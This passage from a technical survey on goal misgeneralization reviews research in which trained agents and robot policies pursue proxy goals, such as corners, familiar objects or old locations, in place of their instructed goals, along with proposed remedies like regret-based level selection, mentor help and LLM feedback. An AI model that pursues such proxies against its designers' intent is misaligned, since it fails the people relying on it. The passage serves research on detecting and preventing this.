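Suppose that shape is twice as salient as colour and $V = 5$. Shape then gets a value of 4 and colour a value of 1. If the agent is offered one object with only the right shape and another with only the right colour, it values the first more by 3. Under the model's choice rule, it picks the first with a probability of about 95%, even though nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

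If the goal input specified the colour, colour would presumably no longer be part of this competition, because the rewarded colour would change from episode to episode. Shape, position and anything else that correlated with the reward would still compete.

In the model, earlier training can also guide the agent's choice when a feature it values is missing. Take two equally salient features and $V = 4$. After training on a red cross, the agent values red and the cross shape at 2 each. The designers then retrain it on a red ring. The ring starts with a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only another 2, split equally between red and the ring shape. The agent now values red at 3, the ring shape at 1 and the cross shape still at 2. If it has to choose between a blue ring and a blue cross, it will tend to choose the cross, although its most recent training was on rings.

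Brown and Young fitted a model with one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained on a single target, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two targets, and did so better than the alternatives they tried. One alternative ignored training order and did nearly as well, so order probably accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents.

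A more serious limitation is that they trained each agent with only one random seed. The seed alone can change what an agent prefers. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, it did, and the agents with a clear preference between a red line and a green one split about evenly. A model given only an agent's training history would make the same prediction for all of them. Some choices that look inexplicable may therefore depend on the network's starting weights, which can't be inferred from the training tasks.

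### Telling a mixture of goals from an accident

An agent can appear to pursue a mixture of goals when it has only one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in a maze with a yellow line. The trained agent couldn't have been looking for the object, but still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the line. The researchers therefore treated an agent that reached one object first in 80% of trials as fully preferring that object, rather than as sometimes pursuing another.

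If the mixture is real, the scene may determine the agent's choice, as implicit goal conditioning implies, or the agent may choose more or less at random. An experimenter could test this by running the agent many times in each level with the same supplied goal. Suppose the agent goes for the ball in half of all episodes. If it always makes the same choice within a level, some feature of the level determines that choice, but if it goes for the ball half the time in every level, the levels' features don't explain its choices.

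Identifying the feature that decides the agent's choice is harder. A researcher who checks 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect to find one that seems to matter. Predicting the agent's choices in new levels guards against this. Changing only the suspected feature is a better test, because two features that occur together in the levels may predict the choice equally well.

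### Whether a fuller description would help

One natural remedy is to tell the agent more. Starace took this approach in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023). Starace argues that goal misgeneralization results from causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that merely correlates with success for its cause. More varied training may help, but designers can't be sure it will remove misleading correlations they don't know about. Starace therefore concentrates on describing the task more precisely.

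Starace treats a reward and a sentence as two languages for communicating the same task. Both lose information about the task, sometimes because the language can't express a distinction, as a language without negation can't express absence, and sometimes because the speaker leaves out details. Starace expects a reward to lose more than a sentence for the same engineering effort, because a reward is a single number while a sentence can combine many parts. Starace measures the information that remains by its entropy, the average amount of information in a message.

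Entropy alone is the wrong measure, though, because a message can contain a lot of information about the wrong things. In the room with balls and boxes, two colours and two shapes make four equally likely goals, or two bits of information. A message that gives only the colour leaves one bit missing. Adding a random serial number makes the message far more informative in Starace's sense, and the missing bit is still missing. What matters is how uncertain the goal remains once the agent has the message:

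$$
H(\text{goal} \mid \text{message}) = 1 \text{ bit for "red"}, \qquad 0 \text{ bits for "red ball"}.
$$

A sentence can reduce this to zero without teaching the agent what the words mean. In CoinRun, for example, the reward already specified the coin exactly, and the coin would still have been at the end of every training level if the agent had also been given the sentence "get the coin".

Words could help if the agent learned their meaning somewhere else. In a room where balls always lie by the door, an agent might take "ball" to mean whatever is by the door. It is more likely to interpret the word correctly, there and elsewhere, if it has also followed instructions about balls in rooms where they lie anywhere. A language model is another source of meaning, since its training text uses "ball" in many contexts that have nothing to do with doors. But the agent still has to connect the word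 to what it sees, and its training scenes may leave that connection ambiguous.

Starace also proposes a definition of goal misgeneralization for agents that receive a task description. Roughly, an agent misgeneralizes if, in a new setting, it is given the description of task $c_1$ but does better at some other task $c_2$. Experimenters can check this by scoring the same behaviour under several tasks, but they need to take care when one task contains another. An agent told to fetch the red key might fetch it in 95% of trials and fetch a blue key in another 3%. It would then score 98% at "fetch any key", so under the definition, a few slips would count as pursuit of the wrong goal.

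Starace's code uses BabyAI, a grid world in which agents carry out simple English instructions, and includes demonstrations for "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". Such a demonstration is informative here only if it is also a cue-conflict test. Starace did not publish the thesis as a paper, so it has not been peer reviewed, and nobody appears to have replicated either this work or that of Dorn and colleagues. The case for fuller descriptions therefore rests mainly on the argument that they remove one source of ambiguity, provided that the agent reads them and has learned what they mean.

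## Robots that ignore their instructions

A full description of the goal helps only if the agent uses it. The largest body of evidence on whether trained agents do so comes from robots. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output a robot arm's movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot data. The instruction is the supplied goal, and the images contain the cues.

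Most of these models learn by imitation. People operate a robot to demonstrate a task, each recording is paired with an instruction, and training adjusts the network to reproduce the demonstrated actions. This training uses no reward, so these models provide evidence about what happens when goals and scenes are correlated in the data, but not about reinforcement learning. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, which *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes as improving the model through interaction with the environment. Few of the published tests include a model trained this way.

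### When the picture gives away the task

Researchers often train and test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks with four main suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene comes with one task, so a model can tell what to do from the picture. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene.

Imitation gives a goal-blind policy little to lose when the scene reveals the task. Let $o$ be the observation, $g$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. If training penalizes the network according to how improbable it considered the demonstrated action, the lowest possible average loss is $H(a \mid o)$ without the instruction and $H(a \mid o, g)$ with it, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. The most that reading can save is therefore

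$$
H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, g) \;=\; H(g \mid o) - H(g \mid o, a) \;\leq\; H(g \mid o).
$$

Once the network has seen the scene, reading the instruction can reduce the loss by at most the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. *APT* (2026) uses this bound to argue that training favours a vision-only policy, because it is simpler and almost as good. The bound shows only that the vision-only policy is almost as good.

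This is the imitation counterpart of the value of reading the goal. In the room with four balls, reading the goal saves 2 bits per episode if the lamp is uninformative and about 0.1 bits if the lamp is right 99% of the time. The saving shrinks by a factor of about 21, compared with 75 when the agent learns from rewards, because imitation penalizes the rare mistakes more heavily.

Large collections of robot data don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes it to limited variety within the smaller datasets that make up a collection and large differences between them. If a kitchen appears in only one dataset, for example, a robot may be able to tell from the kitchen which of that dataset's few tasks to do, without using the instruction.

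### Taking the instruction away

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained with instructions to one trained on images alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models that were already trained, including the open-source OpenVLA-OFT and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, by removing the instruction at test time. The table gives success rates on LIBERO.

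| Suite | Tasks per scene | Trained with instructions | Trained on images alone | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Object | 1 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 1 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 10 | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Without instructions, all three models scored about 10% on the Goal suite, which is what a policy would score if it always did the same one of the suite's ten tasks. With instructions, they all scored over 97%. This is good evidence that such models can follow a changed instruction in an unchanged scene. Unlike the other suites, the Goal suite has demonstrations of ten different tasks in the same scene. But the models had trained on those ten instructions in that scene, so the result doesn't show what they would do with a new one.

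The same difference appears when the instruction is merely vague. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The older model π0, combined with the paper's steering method, still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on the Object suite, but only 5.4% on the Goal suite.

Two benchmarks from 2025 had already drawn attention to the problem, though some of their claims are too strong. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and found its performance on the Object suite largely unchanged, which agrees with the table. They also reported that it got significantly worse only on the Long suite, which contradicts the table. The table's later figures are easier to believe, because nothing in the Goal scene shows which of the ten tasks to do.

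Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still picked up the salad dressing. They write that models' outputs stay the same under corrupted instructions, but they support this with only a few illustrations. They also write that success collapses to 0.0% in their generalized tests, although π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite after they moved the objects. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, later found that random nouns in the instruction barely affected π0.5 on the Object suite, but that an unrelated sentence reduced its success from 98.2% to 64.9%. So the instruction can affect how well the robot performs the familiar task without determining which task it performs.

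There is little evidence on whether reinforcement learning helps. Fei and colleagues included RIPT-VLA, a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, in a test that reworded the instructions. Its success rate fell by 17.4 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for OpenVLA-OFT. But rewording is a poor test of whether a model follows its instructions, because it would not affect a model that understood them perfectly or one that ignored them. There is little reason to expect reinforcement learning alone to solve the problem while each scene comes with only one task.

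### Asking for something else in the same scene

In a more informative test, Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the criterion for success. For example, they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the robots had been trained to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to do the original task.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 such tasks, LIBERO-CF, and recorded which object the gripper touched. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of attempts and the training task's object in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. There were exceptions. In the part of the benchmark based on the Spatial suite, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts and the familiar one in only 37.1%. (A robot can touch both.)

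Fang and colleagues tested whether the robots failed because they lacked the skill to handle the new objects. They removed the training task's object from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over three models, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. So in many cases the models could do the new task but went for the familiar object when it was there. Some of the rise in contact would come from having fewer wrong objects to touch.

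Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested π0.5 on 59 new tasks in familiar scenes. The model succeeded in 21.4% of attempts, compared with 93.8% on the original tasks. It succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, but in none of the 260 attempts when the instruction named a different destination. These success rates depend on both following the instruction and being able to carry it out, so they don't show how many failures came from ignoring the instruction.

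Jiang and colleagues distinguished the two by recording which object the robot went for. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action" models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. On the Object suite, the four models went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original target 80.8% of the time and GR00T 94.2%. Yet simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity, so the instruction had reached the networks but seldom determined the action.

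### Going to where the object used to be

None of this shows whether a robot ignores the instruction or misreads it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these failures with two tests on five tasks from the Object suite. In both tests, they recorded where the gripper first closed.

In the first test, a cue-conflict test, the instruction stayed the same but the requested object swapped places with another. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes.

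This result has two explanations, because the object's old location is also where the scene's usual task takes place. To distinguish them, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, which had stood elsewhere in its own training scenes. A robot that ignored its instructions would go to the place of the scene's usual task, while one that had learned to associate each name with a location would go to where the requested object used to stand.

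| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training location | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly ignored the instruction. The π models responded to it, but treated it as the name of a location, much like the agent that treated "red" as meaning whatever lies in the north corner. The π models would pass a goal-swap test that only checked whether the robot's behaviour changed, even though they almost never picked up the requested object.

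The results for π0.5 are hard to reconcile with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that the model usually went for the original target. Objects in this suite have only two training locations, so for some requests both shortcuts lead to the same place. This overlap can explain at most part of the difference, because a robot using the second shortcut should sometimes have gone for a third object, and π0.5 almost never did in Jiang and colleagues' trials. The two teams may have used differently trained versions of the model.

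Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5 had learned more than its behaviour suggested. The part of the network that produces its actions can receive the instruction directly or through the part that processes the image. The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 episodes with moved objects. By a stricter count, the intact model reached the object in 29 episodes. It reached the object in none with the route through the image blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked.

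So one route helped the robot find the named object, while the other pulled it towards the old location. When the direct route was blocked in the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Throughout training, locating the object and remembering its usual place had led to the same movement, so training did little to favour one over the other.

The ability to find a moved object seems to come from training before LIBERO. Even before π0.5 trained on LIBERO, its attention to an object's name followed the object when it moved. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability by the same stage, although all three models began from the same vision-language model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of π0.5 to a larger network and more varied training data, but nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

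### Labelling one scene with several instructions

If the trouble is that each scene comes with one task, an obvious remedy is to supply more tasks for each scene. Recording new demonstrations is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate them from existing recordings. For a robot that drives around buildings and parks, their method works like this:

1. A program divides each recording into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how the robot moved.
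2. A vision-language model looks at the images and writes instructions that describe what the robot did.
3. At each point where one movement ends and another begins, the vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done there. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the proposal might be to go to the door on the left. The model also names the simple movement that this would require.
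4. A small policy, trained only to carry out simple movements, generates the corresponding actions.
5. The new instruction and actions join the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

The method raises $H(g \mid o)$ by pairing the same image with several instructions that require different actions. As long as the actions match the instructions, a policy that ignores the instructions can no longer fit the data.

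Glossop and colleagues compared models trained with and without these alternative endings on 27 instructions in three real environments. The additional data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The method also about doubled a robot arm's success on six tasks in which other objects were plausible alternatives. Without such distractors, the two models did about equally well, as one would expect if the data mainly taught the robot to read its instructions.

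Human judges found only about 70% of the generated alternative instructions accurate. The rest were often wrong because the movement would probably have caused a collision. The method also doesn't generate new images, so the training data doesn't show what the robot would see after taking the other turning. In one hallway, the model succeeded 63% of the time, but only about 40% when a person walked in front of it, often because it avoided the person and then failed to return to its task.

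Hou and Zhao instead recorded new demonstrations in simulation, with less encouraging results. Training π0.5 on one new task in a familiar scene raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorization. Training it on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%. When they trained it on the same five tasks and all 40 original tasks, success on the new tasks reached only 4%.

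It looks as if the many scenes with a single task outweighed the few that required reading the instructions. But both runs had 200,000 training steps, so the five tasks also got much less training in the larger mixture. The researchers used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on a single graphics card and tested each task only five or ten times, so the failure may reflect the training as much as the data.

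### Rewarding dependence on the instruction

Lian and colleagues tried to get more out of existing data by changing what training rewards. They start from the ratio between the probability of an action given both the image and the instruction, and its probability given the image alone. By Bayes' theorem,

$$
\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, g)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(g \mid o, a) - \log p(g \mid o).
$$

The right-hand side is large when somebody who saw the action could guess the instruction much better than somebody who saw only the scene. An action that the scene alone explains scores zero. Their method, LangForce, approximates this as follows:

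1. It adds 64 trainable tokens, which collect information from the language model and pass it to the part of the network that produces actions.
2. It processes each demonstration twice. Each token can use only what comes before it, so placing the new tokens before the instruction gives them the image alone, and placing them after it gives them both.
3. It trains the network to predict the demonstrated action both ways, with more weight on the version that includes the instruction.
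4. It adds a bonus when the new tokens make the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does.
5. After training, the robot uses only the version that includes the instruction.

On four tasks in a simulator that the model had not trained in, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The additional tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new objective. On a real arm, success at picking up four kinds of vegetable rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. With a block in a colour new to it, the robot still failed most trials, though its successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30.

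It is less clear why the method works. The bonus uses tokens from the pass that sees only the image, so those tokens can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. That pass may still teach the network useful features, but it does not directly reward actions that depend on the instruction. Most of the reported scores are also success rates, which don't show which object the robot went for when it failed. Lian and colleagues think collecting demonstrations in ambiguous scenes is the more fundamental solution.

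Even an objective that rewarded dependence on the instruction could reward a misreading, such as going to where the named object used to be. Fang and colleagues' fix for trained models has the same weakness. It computes the action with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. In their benchmark, π0.5 touched the requested object 40.5% of the time with the fix, up from 30.8%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it with a can of soup that had been moved, successful reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The robot mostly grabbed the butter, which was now where the soup used to be.

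*APT*, which trains the action-producing part of the network before combining it with language, shows a similar trade-off. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it reached the requested object in 50.1% of attempts when the instruction changed, compared with 44.6% for π0.5. When the object moved, however, it succeeded in only 54.9% of attempts, compared with 62.6% for π0.5.

Zhang and colleagues' repair strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one, without further training. In the Object suite, it raised the share of moved objects that π0.5 reached from 22.0% to 52.6%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. But the repair can't make up for understanding that the network lacks. It did not help with the BBQ sauce, whose name hardly directed the network's attention to the bottle.

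## Choosing training levels where the goal and the cue disagree

Most of the robots that ignored their instructions had trained in scenes where the instruction and the scene indicated the same task. Designers can add scenes where the two disagree, as Glossop and colleagues did, but designers may not know which cue their agent relies on. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for levels where the agent does much worse than it could, and trained the agent on those levels. The search doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy goal. Their agents had one fixed goal and no goal input.

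### Distinguishing levels

In the earlier example of a mouse in a maze with cheese, the proxy goal could be the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest path leads to both. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse can go to the corner, stay there and never get the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this difference formally. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the true goal. If walls completely enclose the cheese in a maze, every policy earns zero, so the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. Training on it gives the agent no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner.

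Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment. A very small $\alpha$ with a $\beta$ close to 1 is worrying, because the agent has few chances in training to learn that the proxy is wrong and many chances in deployment to act on it. In the room with four balls, the distinguishing levels are the episodes in which the lamp shows the wrong colour. If the lamp is right in 99% of training episodes, $\alpha$ is 0.01.

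### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to maximize the average return over the training levels, but in practice it falls short by some amount $\varepsilon$, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

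The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

If $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the proxy-following policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, within the permitted 0.02. If also $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, it loses more than 0.72 on average in deployment. Training more accurately, with a smaller $\varepsilon$, would help only gradually. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a policy that loses all of the return in the distinguishing levels is ruled out, but one that loses half of it is still permitted. In general, the average loss in the distinguishing levels can be as high as $\varepsilon / \alpha$.

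The theorem shows only that such a policy would count as a success. Whether training will find it depends on which policies the network learns easily, which the theorem does not cover.

The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret, the agent's regret in the level where it is highest. One can think of this as a game. An adversary, which is just another program, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as possible. The second theorem says that if a policy $\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, it falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return in deployment, provided that the adversary could have chosen any of the deployment levels. Writing $G(\pi;\theta)$ for the regret of $\pi$ in level $\theta$,

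$$
\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{deployment}}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big] \;\leq\; \max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \;\leq\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta} G(\pi';\theta) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.
$$

The first step holds because an average can't exceed the maximum. The last step holds because the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy could have zero regret in every level. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the agent loses at most 0.02 on average in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ is. A policy that loses more than 0.8 in some level by following a proxy doesn't qualify.

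The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary training, though, because coming within 0.02 of the best return in the worst level is much harder than doing so on average. The theorem doesn't show that any training method can achieve the worst-level result. If the adversary's choices fall short of the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe everything it needs. If the designers want a ball or a box equally often but name only the colour, an agent with no other clue to the shape can't get its average regret below 0.5. An agent that minimizes worst-case regret can then still have regret as high as 0.5 in other levels. Telling the agent its full goal would remove this obstacle.

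When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose the levels where the agent's return was lowest, it mostly chose impossible ones. In one of their mazes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the chosen levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did badly even in levels where the cheese and the corner did not conflict. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible level.

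### Searching for the levels

The experiments compared three training methods:

- *Domain randomization* draws new levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent on all of them. It aims for the highest average return.
- *Prioritized level replay* is the method AdA used. The version here tests the agent on new random levels without training on them, and adds the ones with the highest regret to its store.
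- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels. Each copy differs by 12 small edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position.

Replay can only repeat distinguishing levels that the random generator has already produced. ACCEL can turn one such level into many by editing it. In the main experiments, the researchers restricted ACCEL's edits so that none could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

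Replay and ACCEL both use the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return. The researchers used two estimators. The exact estimator solves each level with a graph algorithm. For example, if the cheese is $d$ steps away, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied at each step. The sampled estimator replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved in that level.

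The sampled estimator can miss the levels the method is supposed to find. An agent that always follows the lamp scores 0 whenever the lamp is wrong, so the highest return it has achieved in those episodes is also 0. Its estimated regret is then 0, although its true regret is 1. XLand's task filter has a similar weakness, and selecting levels by regret avoids it only if the estimate reflects what the agent could have achieved.

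### Results in three mazes

In all three environments, the agent saw an entire 13-by-13 maze and had no memory. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Environment | What earned a reward | What varied in training | What went with the reward in ordinary levels | What changed in distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
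|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | The walls and the starting position | The top left corner | The cheese could be anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | The walls and all positions | A dish in the same square | The cheese and the dish had separate positions | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | The walls and all positions | Collecting keys, because there were 3 keys and 10 chests | There were 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

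Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization competently pursued the proxy. They still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

The 10% figure is much higher than the 2% that Langosco and colleagues found sufficient in CoinRun. The number of distinguishing levels also seems to matter less than their share. With the paper's settings, a run of domain randomization in the first maze goes through roughly 1.6 million levels. At a 1% share, the agent should have seen about 16,000 distinguishing levels, but it still learned to go to the corner.

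The methods based on regret needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the first maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret still worked in all three environments at every positive share, including one in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, the random generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels at that share in a run of 200 million training steps. ACCEL could find one of these, detect its high regret and fill its store with variations of it.

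Training for longer did not close the gap between domain randomization and the regret-based methods. In the maze with the dish, extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion gradually solved the problem at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, the agent was still more likely to pursue the proxy than most agents trained on high-regret levels for 200 million steps. The longer runs also used more computing time than the regret-based methods, even though those methods take about twice as much per training step because they also test the agent on levels they don't use for training.

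The required share also depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. The researchers made the dish more conspicuous by repeating it in six of the grids of numbers that made up the agent's input, while the cheese appeared in only one. When the dish also appeared in only one, domain randomization was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods did about equally well however often the dish appeared. Designers who don't know which cue their agent will learn most easily can't work out in advance how many distinguishing levels domain randomization will need.

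#### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the sampled estimator did worse than domain randomization. A level with only three chests offers few chances to get a high return by luck, so the highest return the agent had achieved was a poor estimate of the highest possible return. ACCEL seems to have made this problem worse by using these estimates to choose which levels to copy. Replay with the same estimator was less affected.

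This failure matters because few real tasks have an algorithm that finds the best possible return. For keys and chests, the researchers' program computed it by comparing 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect the objects. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires knowing the optimal policy.

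That paper instead chooses levels by their learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is a sensible way to find levels of the right difficulty, but it would probably be poor at finding proxy goals. The score is 0 whether the agent always fails or always succeeds. If an agent that follows a proxy succeeds in a distinguishing level once in a hundred attempts, the score is 0.0099, against a maximum of 0.25.

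The researchers took one agent from each training configuration and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally got the cheese in more of these places, but even some successful agents failed in others.

### If the levels or the rewards aren't available

The method assumes that the agent can train in distinguishing levels. The restricted version of ACCEL failed when the training distribution contained none, because it had none to copy. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could produce its own distinguishing levels. The designers still had to decide that the cheese could move, but they didn't have to know that the agent was relying on the corner.

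The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong in these rare levels, and selecting levels by regret could then make the problem worse. Suppose a bug in one room in a thousand rewards the agent for touching a red lamp instead of the red ball. An agent that correctly fetches the ball has high regret there, so the adversary would keep choosing that room and the agent would learn to touch lamps.

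Researchers have tried to do without these rewards. The 2023 paper *CoinRun*, named after the game, describes an agent that first learned from rewards in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards, and the paper reports that it generalized to the correct goal. Like the other CoinRun agents, it had one fixed goal and no goal input. If the approach worked more widely, designers would still need levels where the goal and the cue disagree, but they would not need a reliable reward in those levels.

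### Asking a mentor

Another option is to let the agent ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar after training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level. Its goal was fixed as getting the coin, and it received no goal as input. They trained a second agent with the coin in random places and used it as the mentor. The mentor chose the first agent's next action whenever the first agent asked for help.

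The researchers first made the agent ask whenever its action probabilities suggested it was unsure, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. They tested five such measures on 1,000 levels. All five improved the agent's performance, and they did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked at the wall on the far right, after running past the coin. It was confidently pursuing the wrong goal, so it had no particular reason to be unsure when it saw the coin.

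They then used an anomaly detector, a program trained to recognize observations unlike those in the training levels. It did better than the measures of uncertainty when applied to the agent's internal activity, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image. Asking the mentor for help at random moments did about as well as the detectors, and clearly better than the measures of uncertainty, for the same amount of help. Random requests probably brought the mentor in earlier, before the agent had missed the coin.

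To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The one given the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal activity asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to their agents' value estimates.

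If an agent's network has discarded the information that separates the true goal from the proxy, a method that relies only on the network's internal activity can't use that information to decide when to ask. For an agent with a supplied goal, an anomaly detector would also have to consider the goal and the scene together. If the lamp always matched the goal during training, a red lamp and the goal "blue" would each be familiar to the agent, and only the combination would be unfamiliar.

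### Asking a language model what could go wrong

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to look for proxy goals during training. They worked with the Procgen maze, where the agent had the fixed goal of reaching the cheese and no goal input. The layout varied, but during training the cheese always lay within a region in the upper right corner, whose size they changed between experiments. In the test, it could be anywhere. Their method has five steps:

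1. Train the agent for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then pause.
2. Give GPT-4 Turbo a description of the environment and a sample of 300 paths the agent has taken, and ask how the training might lead to the wrong goal.
3. Follow its suggestion to move the cheese, and record the agent's behaviour in the new mazes.
4. Ask GPT-4 which path it prefers in each of 1,800 pairs, and train a reward model to predict these preferences.
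5. Finish training the agent in the original mazes, using the reward model.

GPT-4 identified in 80% of queries that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The feedback improved the agent's test performance for seven of the ten region sizes, most at size 4, and made little difference for the other three.

The designers use the new mazes only to collect GPT-4's preferences, so the method needs neither the true reward in those mazes nor any training there. But the feedback did not help when the region had a size of 1, because the cheese was then always in the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory explain that this makes the intended goal and the proxy indistinguishable. GPT-4 had identified the problem, but the agent went back to mazes where going to the corner always reached the cheese.

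Identifying it was also fairly easy here, because the prompt stated that the aim was to generalize the goal correctly, and the maze was a published example of goal misgeneralization that may have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers describe one agent trained with feedback and one without in this set-up, so some of the differences may come from chance. A language model could still help by suggesting which features of a level an adversary should be able to change, which designers using ACCEL otherwise have to specify themselves.

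### Choosing the goal along with the level

When the agent receives its goal as input, the adversary can choose that too. The regret to minimize is then the worst over all combinations of a level $\theta$ and a goal $g$:

$$
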